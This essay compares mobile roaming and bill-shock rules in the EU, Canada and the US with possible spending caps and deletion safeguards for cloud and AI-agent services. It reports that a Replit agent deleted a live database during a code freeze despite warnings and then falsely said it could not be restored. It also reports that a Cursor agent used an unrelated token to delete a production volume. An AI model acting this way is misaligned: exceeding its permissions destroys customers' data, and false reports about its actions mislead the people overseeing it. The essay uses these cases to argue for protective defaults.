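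Neither regulation gives a reason for the exemption in the parts that explain the cut-off. One likely reason is that a smart meter can't read or reply to a text message. Another is that cutting off a burglar alarm or a card terminal could do more harm than a large bill. Businesses also buy many of these connections in bulk and can negotiate their own terms. The 2022 regulation describes machine-to-machine roaming as important for digitising European industry, so lawmakers may not have wanted to hinder it.

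The first reason is weak because the operator could send the message to whoever pays the bill. The second is much stronger for some devices than for others. A medical alarm shouldn't lose its connection over €50, but a tracker on a hobbyist's boat could go offline for a day without much trouble.

Unattended devices arguably need a cap more than phones do, since nobody is watching them. A faulty tracker outside the EU that sent one megabyte a minute, at a hypothetical €5 per megabyte, would cost €7,200 a day. A phone that did the same would reach the default limit after ten minutes.

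An agent running on a phone would probably still be subject to the cap, because the exemption is for devices made to communicate with other machines. But a law on cloud spending that copied the exemption would leave out much of the activity that now needs a limit, because most cloud software already runs with little human interaction, whether or not it involves AI. A better law would require that warnings go to a person and let customers remove the cap from services that have to stay on.

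An agent also creates a problem that a smart meter doesn't, because the agent can read the message and might well reply that it wants to continue.

### Canada's Wireless Code and the right to say yes

According to Mondaq's *CRTC bans cellphone unlocking fees new devices to be unlocked*, a customer of the Canadian operator Bell received a bill of more than C$1,700 for one month. Her son, a minor on her family plan, had used up his data. Bell texted him to ask whether he wanted more, and he only had to reply "Yes".

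Canada already had caps that were supposed to prevent such bills. The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the telecoms regulator, had written a mandatory code of conduct for mobile operators that took effect on 2 December 2013 (Meyer, 2013). The code limits charges for exceeding a data allowance to C$50 a month and data roaming charges to C$100 a month, unless the customer agrees to pay more. Unlike the EU rule, it also covers excess data use at home.

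The weakness was that the phone's user could agree to charges that somebody else had to pay. In its revision, the CRTC (2017) made clear that by default only the account holder can consent to charges on a family or shared plan, but they can authorise other users to do so.

The revision also clarified that each cap covers the whole account, regardless of the number of devices or users (CRTC, *Your Rights as a Wireless Consumer*, 2017). If an operator had applied the C$50 cap to each phone separately, a family of four could have owed C$200.

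The changes took effect on 1 December 2017, but some operators needed longer. Koodo couldn't make the required improvements to its roaming messages and blocks in time, according to its *CRTC Wireless Code*, and the CRTC gave it until the end of March 2018.

The amounts appear to be unchanged since 2013. Rogers' *The Wireless Code*, a help page from one of Canada's large operators, still lists C$50 and C$100. When a cap stops a customer's data, the account holder or an authorised user can sign in and restore it for the rest of the billing cycle. An agent with the account holder's password could presumably do the same.

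It's hard to know how much the 2017 revision reduced disputes. Comparing complaint numbers before and after wouldn't settle it, because the CRTC banned locked phones and improved trial periods on the same day. Publicity about new rights may also encourage people to complain. A better measure would be the number of bills that exceeded the caps without the account holder's approval. If operators followed the code, that number should have fallen almost to zero.

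### A legal mandate for cloud providers

The best argument for a law is that providers can't quietly drop the default. GitHub's automatic $0 budget lasted about two months for businesses, and OpenAI turned its caps into alerts before restoring them as an opt-in. The EU's €50 limit has lasted 16 years, through two new versions of the regulation. A law would also apply to all providers, so none would risk losing customers to a competitor that never cuts anyone off.

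Spending caps are easier to apply to phones than to cloud accounts because operators can usually measure data use quickly, a lost connection does limited harm, and the rules mainly protect consumers.

Speed is the easiest of these differences to handle, because cloud providers already record usage quickly. The larger problem is how much a customer can spend during a delay. A phone downloading ten megabytes a second would use six gigabytes in ten minutes, which would cost €6.60 at the 2026 surcharge. The runaway accounting agent would have spent more than $8,000 in the same time.

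A mobile operator can easily absorb €6.60. If a cloud provider had to absorb $8,000, it would probably enforce caps faster, but it might also require prepayment or limit how quickly new accounts can spend.

A cloud law shouldn't copy the EU's exception for networks without real-time monitoring. A mobile operator depends on a foreign company for roaming usage data, but AWS and Google mostly measure usage on their own systems, so the same exception would give cloud providers a reason to keep measurement slow.

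A more serious difference is that cutting off a cloud service can do more harm than cutting off roaming data. The EU limit stops only data, so a traveller can still make calls, send texts and use Wi-Fi. A cap that takes down an online shop also affects the shop's customers, who never agreed to it. A law could reduce the damage by requiring providers to block new paid use without deleting anything, as Google Cloud's caps do. The comparison with phones works for a new project with no users but not for a hospital's booking system.

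The EU limit covers business phones as well as private ones, which makes it more relevant to cloud providers, since many of their customers are firms. BEREC lets operators apply the limit either to the whole contract or to each SIM card, as long as they make clear which they mean. A company with 200 phones would have a total limit of €50 if it applied to the contract and €10,000 if it applied to each SIM card.

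The CRTC's *Wireless Code* (2017) covers individuals and small businesses. In its guide for business accounts, Rogers explains that when an account reaches the C$50 cap, only the phones that have used up their own data lose access. Customers can also agree in advance to pay roaming charges above the cap. Agreeing in advance suits a firm whose staff must stay connected, although a permanent agreement is easy to forget.

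Still, we can learn fairly little from these rules about firms whose product runs on the capped service. A plumber can keep fixing pipes without mobile data, but a software company can't provide its product when its servers stop.

It therefore seems reasonable to require providers to cap spending by default for individuals and small businesses, and to offer larger firms a cap that works. Providers may not know how big a customer is, so the simplest version would put the cap on every new account and let any customer remove it.

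Providers would need to take more care with existing customers, since a sudden cap could shut down services that have run for years. The EU gave mobile customers four months to choose their own limit before the default took effect. Cloud customers would probably need longer, and providers could exempt accounts with live services unless the owner asked for a cap.

The law also shouldn't set a fixed amount. The EU's default roaming cap has stayed at €50 since 2010, while the price of roaming data within the EU has fallen by more than 99%. Cloud prices and workloads vary far more than phone use, so a single figure would be too low for many businesses from the start. The law could instead require providers to ask each new customer for a monthly budget and to apply a low default if the customer doesn't answer.

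## Usage alerts for US mobile phones and what they did to prices

A rule against surprise bills reduces the income of the companies that send them, and they may raise other prices to compensate. American mobile carriers began sending usage alerts by default in 2012 and 2013. Grubb and Osborne (2015), in *Cellular Service Demand*, estimate that alerts would have left the average customer $33 a year worse off, because carriers would have changed their prices. This figure comes from a simulation based on bills from 2002 to 2004, so it doesn't show what carriers did after the alerts began. A default cap on cloud spending would probably have a smaller effect on prices.

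### From a proposed rule to a voluntary agreement

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, began by asking whether alerts and cut-offs like the EU's would be feasible in the United States, in its May 2010 notice *Comment Sought on Measures Designed To Assist U.S. Wireless Consumers*.

An FCC survey that spring found that 30 million Americans, or one in six mobile users, had experienced bill shock, according to Marketing Dive's *FCC proposes rules to help mobile subscribers avoid bill shock*. More than half of them had seen their bill rise by $50 or more. An FCC commissioner cited a higher figure from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, which found that more than a third of Americans had received unexpected charges on their mobile bills in the previous year. The figures may differ because an unexpected charge can be only a few dollars,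 while the FCC defined bill shock as a sudden increase in the bill.

In October 2010 the FCC proposed, in *Empowering Consumers to Avoid Bill Shock*, that carriers alert customers when they approached their limit for calls, texts or data and again when they reached it, and warn them about roaming charges. It also asked for views on cut-offs and on caps that customers set themselves, but proposed neither. The FCC estimated that the rule would cost carriers $10 million and take 210,000 hours of work a year. The $10 million comes to less than four cents for each of the more than 270 million mobile customers, so any large effect on prices would have to come from lost fees.

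A year later the FCC put its rule on hold because the carriers' trade group, CTIA, had promised that its members would send alerts voluntarily (Next TV, *FCC Puts Bill Shock Proposal on Hold*). Carriers had to provide two of the four types of alert by 17 October 2012 and all four by 17 April 2013 (Wirefly, *CTIA, FCC team up to unveil plan to help fight bill shock*, 2011). FCC commissioner Clyburn said in *Wireless Carrier Usage Alerts to Prevent Bill Shock* (2012) that every participating carrier had met the first deadline.

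Customers get the alerts unless they opt out, as the Free State Foundation (2011), a think tank, noted. But a customer who misses an alert keeps being charged, whereas the EU's rule cuts off roaming data at the limit. Free Press' *Consumers Need Real Protection from Bill Shock* (2011) also objected that the agreement wasn't an FCC rule and that the FCC couldn't enforce it.

### How carriers profit from customers' mistakes

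Many phone plans charged a monthly fee for an allowance of minutes and a high overage fee for each extra minute. Grubb (2015), in *Overconfident Consumers in the Marketplace*, explains why these plans appeal to customers who misjudge their own use. They may be right about how much they call on average, but they underestimate how much it varies from month to month.

In Grubb's example, a carrier spends $40 a month to serve a customer, plus 10 cents for each minute of calls. The customer is equally likely to need 100, 400 or 700 minutes, but feels certain of needing 400. The table compares a plan priced at cost with one that charges $60 for 400 minutes and 45 cents for each extra minute.

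| | Plan priced at cost | $60 plan with overage fees |
|---|---|---|
| Bill for 100 minutes | $50 | $60 |
| Bill for 400 minutes | $80 | $60 |
| Bill for 700 minutes | $110 | $195 |
| Bill the customer expects | $80 | $60 |
| Actual average bill | $80 | $105 |

The customer chooses the $60 plan to save $20 a month and ends up paying $25 more on average. A carrier that charged only its costs would lose these customers, so competition doesn't get rid of overage fees. According to Grubb, competition mainly lowers the monthly fee.

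It also matters whether customers keep track of their use. Someone who knows they have run out of minutes can save a long call for next month. If they don't know, they make the call and learn what it cost from the bill. An alert tells them they are out of minutes before they make the call.

Careful customers can benefit from other people's mistakes. Grubb gives the example of a competitive market for bank accounts in which half the customers each pay $100 a year in overdraft fees that they didn't expect. Competition forces banks to return that money by charging $50 a year less for every account. Careful customers then pay $50 less than their accounts cost to run, and the others pay $50 more. A rule that ended the overdraft fees would also end the careful customers' discount.

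Whether requiring usage alerts helps overall depends partly on whether customers realise that they don't track their use. In Grubb's (2015) model in *Consumer Inattention and Bill-Shock Regulation*, customers who realise this allow for surprise fees when they choose a plan. The fees then help carriers charge different kinds of customers different amounts, and in a fairly competitive market alerts can do more harm than good. If some customers are attentive and others only think they are, alerts increase total welfare and can benefit customers.

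### The $33 estimate

Grubb and Osborne studied the monthly bills of students who were customers of one national carrier. About 20% of those on plans costing $35 to $55 paid overage fees of roughly $20 a month, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *UTM professor explores impact of cellphone bill-shock warnings*. The estimate took four steps:

1. They used the students' choices of plan and their monthly calls to infer what the students had expected to use and how they learned from their bills. The students underestimated the uncertainty in their own forecasts by 62%.
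2. They simulated an alert that told students when they had used up their minutes, after which the students made fewer calls. At unchanged prices, this would have saved each student about $103 a year.
3. They let the carriers in the model choose new prices.
4. They calculated the change in customers' welfare, which is roughly the value of their calls minus what they pay.

In *Cell phone 'bill shock' warnings can leave consumers worse off* (2015), Osborne explains that the average student was $33 a year worse off after monthly fees rose, allowances shrank and some overage fees fell. Some students also chose worse plans because they misunderstood the new prices. Students who stayed on the most expensive plans did best.

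The estimated loss of $33 a year is quite uncertain. Grubb and Osborne estimated it at about $25 in a 2011 draft and about $2 in a 2012 version. The students may not have resembled other customers, and their plans sold minutes rather than data. Grubb has also noted that the calculation assumes customers don't mind unpredictable bills. Many people would pay something to avoid an unexpectedly high bill, which could offset a loss of only $2.75 a month.

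Overconfidence cost the students $76 a year, more than twice the loss from alerts. Without overconfidence, alerts would have made little difference.

### An example with 100 customers

In an invented example, a carrier has 100 customers who each pay $40 a month. Eighty stay within their allowance, and the other 20 each use 40 extra minutes at 50 cents a minute. When alerts begin, those 20 each cut their extra use to ten minutes. The carrier would lose $300 a month, so it raises the monthly fee by $3 to keep its revenue at $4,400. Each heavy user valued the 30 minutes of calls they gave up at 25 cents a minute.

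| Per month | 80 careful customers | 20 heavy users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill before alerts | $40 | $60 | $44 |
| Bill with alerts and the old fee | $40 | $45 | $41 |
| Bill with alerts and the new fee | $43 | $48 | $44 |
| Value of calls given up | $0 | $7.50 | $1.50 |
| Overall gain or loss | −$3 | +$4.50 | −$1.50 |

The average bill is the same before and after the alerts, but people make fewer calls, so the average customer is $1.50 a month worse off. Careful customers lose because their monthly fees had been kept down by heavy users' overage fees.

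The result depends on how much the heavy users valued the lost calls. If they had made those calls by accident and got nothing from them, the average loss would be zero. The careful customers would still each pay $3 more, and the heavy users would each save $12.

### Later studies

Jiang (2014) simulated the usage-alert rule with nationally representative data from all carriers. In the simulation, monthly fees rose by 39% to 45% and overage fees fell by 57% to 63%. Most customers lost, but heavy users gained enough to make the average effect positive.

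In a 2022 simulation, Chen, Jiang and Syed Shah found that carriers would lower monthly fees and overage prices but also shrink allowances. Customers and carriers would both gain, by a total of $307 million a month, because more people would buy a phone plan. The simulations' results differ too much to conclude that protection from surprise bills must raise prices.

The question would be hard to settle by comparing actual prices before and after April 2013, because phone plans were also changing for other reasons. By June 2014, Grubb notes, Verizon was selling unlimited calls and texts with one gigabyte of data for $60 a month, plus $15 for every extra 500 megabytes. T-Mobile charged $50 for a similar plan and avoided surprise bills by slowing the connection after the first gigabyte.

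There is some evidence from real customers in other industries. Jacobsen and Stewart (2025) found that a programme warning households about unusually high energy use reduced average electricity and gas use by about 0.5%, with the largest effects among the heaviest users. For credit cards, Grubb cites an estimate that fee reductions under a 2009 US law saved cardholders $12.6 billion a year, so banks evidently couldn't recover all the lost fees by raising other charges.

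### Would spending caps raise cloud prices?

Cloud and API providers don't seem to publish how much they earn from accidental use, so outsiders can't estimate the effect on prices with much confidence. Still, there are good reasons to expect a smaller effect than for phones.

Overage fees were a substantial part of the carrier's income. If 20% of students paid an extra $20 a month, the fees averaged $4 per student, or about 9% of a $45 monthly fee. Very large cloud bills are probably much rarer. Suppose a provider has a million small customers who pay $50 a month, and each year one in 1,000 runs up an accidental bill of $5,000. Those bills would add $5 million to ordinary annual income of $600 million, or 0.8%.

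Providers also refund some of this money. If the provider in this example kept 29% of each accidental bill, as AWS did with the DN42 operator, it would earn about $1.5 million from accidents. It could replace that income by charging each customer 12 cents more a month. Even if accidents were ten times as common, the increase would be only $1.21, or about 2.4%.

A provider may not need to replace all the revenue it loses by capping accidental use, because supplying that use also costs money. If it settled accidental charges for 29% of the list price, and the chips and electricity cost more than that, it would lose money on every accident and a cap would save it money.

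A cap often prevents use that is worthless to the customer. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 was repeating a correction that kept failing, and its owner would have lost nothing if the provider had stopped it. In the phone example, by contrast, the average loss came entirely from calls that people had wanted to make. A cap that stops a popular application may also prevent use worth far more than it costs.

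The argument about phones applies better to subscriptions with an allowance and extra charges, such as GitHub's Copilot, than to most cloud services. If a few heavy users pay most of the extra charges, the subscription may be cheaper for everyone else, and a default limit of $0 on those charges could push up the monthly fee. Most cloud services charge for each unit from the start, with no penalty price for going over an allowance, so their customers have less of a hidden discount to lose.

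Providers may earn more from customers' small mistakes than from large ones. A forgotten server at ten cents an hour costs about $73 a month, and its owner may pay for years without noticing or asking for a refund. A $250 cap wouldn't stop this, so good warnings about idle servers may reduce providers' revenue more than caps would.

The risk of losing angry customers gives a provider little commercial reason to prevent surprise bills for its smallest customers. The three-person agency had been paying AWS at most $15 a month, and at that rate it would take nearly 78 years to spend the $14,000 it was charged in a day. If AWS kept the full amount, it could lose the agency forever and still come out ahead, unless supplying the models cost nearly that much. The better commercial argument is that some small customers grow into large ones, and that stories about huge bills put off people who haven't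 signed up yet. The simulation by Chen and colleagues supports the second point for phones, since the gains came from new customers. It is a guess that fear of a huge bill keeps many people away from cloud services.

Competition may not lead providers to set default caps, even if caps cost little. A customer who is sure their agent will never get stuck in a loop sees no reason to pay extra for protection, much as the overconfident phone customer preferred the $60 plan. A provider that charged slightly more and absorbed overruns could lose customers to one with a lower advertised price and no cap.

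If providers absorbed overruns, careful customers would also end up paying for careless ones, the reverse of what happened with overage fees. The cost would depend largely on how far billing lags behind usage, so careful customers would have good reason to want faster caps even if they never reached one.

A provider could measure most of this by giving a random half of its new accounts a default cap for a year, letting everyone change the setting, and comparing the two groups' spending, refunds, support costs and departures. The comparison would show how much income the cap removes, and therefore how large a price rise the provider could justify.

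## Deleted databases: serious damage at almost no cost

Comparing accounts with and without a spending cap would show how much money the cap saves, but some of the worst damage agents have done never appeared on a bill. Agents deleted one company's live database in July 2025 and another's in April 2026. Spending limits can't catch this kind of damage, because a deletion can lower the customer's bill by freeing storage. Defaults help here if they make deletions slow, reversible or hard to authorise.

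### Replit's agent and the shared database

Replit sells an online tool that lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with it. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted the app's live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr reports that the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters.

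The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database to an earlier state. This was false, and he recovered the data himself, so the lasting damage was small. But a less persistent customer might have believed the agent and given up.

Lemkin was spending heavily before the deletion. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes him saying he had paid $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan after three and a half days, and more than $200 in a single day. A $250 cap would have interrupted him well before the deletion, but he wrote that he wasn't even mad about the cost, so he would presumably have raised it. At $200 a day, the agent cost about 14 cents a minute. A deletion takes a few seconds, so a cap low enough to prevent one would also prevent all useful work.

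The main fault was that the app's test and live versions shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised. Replit changed this default within days. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that developers would test changes on a separate development database by default.

Replit now bars its agent from modifying the live database, although the agent can read a copy. When a customer publishes a new version of an app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and waits for approval. By default, Replit also keeps a seven-day history of the live database, and the customer can restore the database to any second in that period.

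The separation doesn't fully protect the live data. The agent can change the structure of the development database, and publishing applies the new structure to the live one. If the agent renames a column and the customer doesn't confirm the new name when Replit asks, the live data in that column disappears. The customer would then need the seven-day history to get it back.

Some customers found the split inconvenient. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user called it "a little annoying", and another suggested connecting the live app to the development database. That would work, but it would give the agent access to live data again. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user who had worked with databases since 1989 couldn't find a way to change a field's type together with its existing data. Replit now offers a guided process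 for such changes that includes a temporary copy of the live app for testing.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database, according to its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

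1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a problem with a credential.
2. It looked for another credential and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted the database.
3. It used the token to delete a Railway volume, which is a virtual disk. This volume held the live data.
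4. Railway's API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits the task the agent was doing.

Railway's version, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on most points. The token had access to the whole account. Crane complained that every Railway token could do everything, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Both are partly right, because Railway's narrowest token is limited to a single environment but, as The Daily WTF points out, can do anything there. So a token created to manage the live site's domains could still delete the live database.

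The two accounts differ more on backups. Crane believed that Railway stored backups on the same volume as the data and that they had been deleted with it. The newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

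Railway also kept copies at another site in case of disasters. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything. Once he and Railway's chief executive were in contact, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes, as Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). By then, the deletion had already disrupted the rental firms' Saturday business.

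Railway already had a safer default, but only for deletions through its dashboard, the website where people manage their projects. In August 2025, it introduced a 48-hour grace period in which customers could restore a volume deleted there (*Changelog #0252*, 2025). The API, which agents are more likely to use, still deleted volumes immediately.

Railway had a warning eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the customer antjanlaban reported deleting the wrong volume through the same API call and losing live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the grace period covered only the dashboard, but didn't mention the disaster copies, which might have helped. Railway extended the 48-hour grace period to the API after Crane's post had drawn millions of views, and announced the change in *Changelog #0288* (2026) a week after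 the PocketOS deletion. Publicity seems to have mattered here, as it did for Google's refunds.

### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the provider keeps deleted data for a set time so that the customer can restore it. After a mass deletion of its own, the software company Atlassian promised to apply this to all its systems. Railway waits 48 hours before deleting data permanently and emails the customer a link to cancel the deletion. Replit keeps a live database for seven days after a customer removes it.

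Railway's two-day delay is rather short. If it had covered the PocketOS deletion, it would have run from Friday afternoon to Sunday afternoon. A business that closed for the weekend could have noticed the deletion only after the delay had ended. Seven days would be a better default because it almost always includes several working days.

The extra storage costs little. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the customer meirelon put the cost of a 116-megabyte volume at about two cents a month. At that rate, keeping a 100-gigabyte volume costs a little over $1 for two more days and about $4 for seven.

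The delay also causes other problems. Railway told meirelon's software that it had deleted the volume, but the volume stayed on the list, so meirelon kept trying to delete it. A message saying that Railway would keep the data for 48 hours would have prevented the confusion. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on the free plan couldn't install a replacement because the old volume still counted towards their storage allowance, and customers can't force the deletion.

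That restriction is annoying, but without it an agent could use the customer's token to force a deletion and skip the wait. Railway would do better to stop counting volumes awaiting deletion towards the allowance. People who need to erase leaked personal data quickly would still have to wait or contact support.

The delay also has to cover every way of destroying data. In *Production Data Loss* (2026), the customer muckenhammer-create learned that Railway could restore a deleted volume but not one that had been emptied and left in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reports that a command run inside a Railway database erased a business's bookings and financial records. The volume was intact, so neither the grace period nor the disaster copies applied. A continuous history like Replit's would cover this, but it uses more storage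 the more often the data changes. Railway offers one too, but customers have to turn it on.

### Backups that the same credential can't erase

A backup is much less useful if the same credential can delete both the data and the backup. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, the customer tlonny raised this risk months before the PocketOS deletion. Railway now delays deleting backups as well, but its *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Customers also have to schedule these backups themselves.

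Some services store backups separately from the original volume. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes one that keeps them in a "vault", from which customers can restore data after losing the volume. But separate storage isn't enough if one token can access both the volume and its backups. A safer default would let ordinary tokens create backups but not delete them before they expire.

Customers can build something similar by exporting a copy to another site each day. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* gives a storage price of 1.5 cents per gigabyte a month. For a 10-gigabyte export kept for 28 days, the cost is:

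10 GB × 28 copies × $0.015 = $4.20 a month

That is very cheap for a car rental business but noticeable for a hobbyist with several abandoned projects. Railway's example also stores the copies in the same project as the database, where a token for the whole account could presumably delete both. Storing the copies with another company, under a separate key, would be safer. Since August 2026, customers have at least been able to restore a storage bucket that is awaiting deletion, according to Railway's *Changelog #0303* (2026).

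Railway already keeps disaster copies of customers' volumes, so it could let customers restore from them directly. It would pay for some extra computing and support, but Crane would have had his answer on Friday.

### Narrow permissions for new tokens

If Crane's token had been able to manage only domains, Railway would have refused the deletion. At the cloud provider Akamai, a token can't delete a volume without a separate permission for volumes, according to Akamai's *Delete a volume*. But Akamai's deletions can't be undone, so a token with that permission is more dangerous than its equivalent at Railway.

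Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single environment, but no way to limit a token to certain types of action. Even after the PocketOS deletion, customers apparently can't create a token that can only manage domains.

Narrow permissions take some time and patience to set up, because customers have to know in advance which ones a program will need, and the program fails if they leave one out. Many will then create a token with full access just to make the error go away. Providers could make setup easier by offering ready-made choices such as "manage domains", with deletion as a separate checkbox that is unchecked by default.

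Giving new tokens fewer permissions doesn't fix the old ones still in customers' files, like the one the agent found at PocketOS. After warning the owners, a provider could also remove the delete permission from old tokens that have never been used to delete anything. This would occasionally break a clean-up script that runs once a year, but the owner could restore the permission.

### Human confirmation of irreversible acts

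Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name wouldn't stop an agent, since this one had already supplied the volume's ID. Approval on the owner's phone would work much better, as it would for lifting a spending cap.

Railway's own agent already works similarly, proposing changes that take effect only when the customer applies them. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (2026), the customer danniel-porto thought the agent had erased a live database. Railway replied automatically that the proposed changes showed as "Discarded", so the data should still have been there. The customer apparently lost nothing.

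The main drawback of requiring approval for deletions is that it disrupts automated work. Some teams create and delete test databases all day, and a script that runs at 3 a.m. can't wait for someone to pick up a phone. People who receive 20 requests a day will also start approving them without reading them. Providers could require approval only for volumes that are more than a week old and in use by a live service. That rule would have covered the PocketOS volume but not a test database created that morning.

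Delayed deletion looks like the best of these defaults to adopt first. It doesn't require the provider to guess which deletions are mistakes, it works while the owner is asleep, and it lets existing scripts run unchanged. Confirmation is more useful for actions that a provider can't undo, such as sending an email.

### Which limits respond to which actions

The table gives rough costs for six actions. Only the first row includes the cost of the agent's own model use. The email cost assumes a price of ten cents per thousand messages.

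| Action | Rough cost | Hard cap | Anomaly hold | New-account limit | Delayed deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated model calls | $50,000 in under an hour in the worst case above | Yes, if it is fast | Yes | Yes | No |
| Launching servers | $10.77 an hour for the five planned in the DN42 case | Yes, but often late | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deleting a database | Nothing | No | Only if it monitors deletions | No | Yes |
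| Sending 100,000 emails | $10 | Only if it is very low | Yes, if it counts messages | Yes, if it limits messages | No |
| Opening fake accounts | Little or nothing | No | Sometimes | Only by restricting what each account can do | No |
| Publishing harmful code | Nothing | No | Rarely | Only if newcomers need approval | No |

The actions that a hard spending cap fails to stop are mostly the cheapest ones. Request limits have a similar weakness. Railway allows Pro customers 10,000 API requests an hour, and deleting the PocketOS volume took only one request.

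### Harm that needs a lot of computing

Budgets can still limit how large some kinds of harm become and how long they last. The planned DN42 scan, for example, needed expensive servers to reach its intended speed. A budget also limits how many agents someone can run at once. If each agent costs $200 a day, running 1,000 would cost $200,000 a day, while a daily cap of $2,000 would allow only ten.

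A budget can also end a run that has gone wrong. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, and may make things worse while trying to fix it. At 14 cents a minute, a $20 limit would stop such an agent after about two hours and 20 minutes. That wouldn't save a database deleted in the first nine seconds, but it might stop the agent before it deleted another.

A spending cap protects less when each harmful act is cheap. At ten cents per thousand emails, a $5 cap still allows 50,000 messages. A limit of 200 messages a day on new accounts would reduce the damage far more, and most beginners would never notice it. The dollar cap also allows more harm if prices fall. For actions like these, providers should limit the number of messages, accounts or deletions directly.
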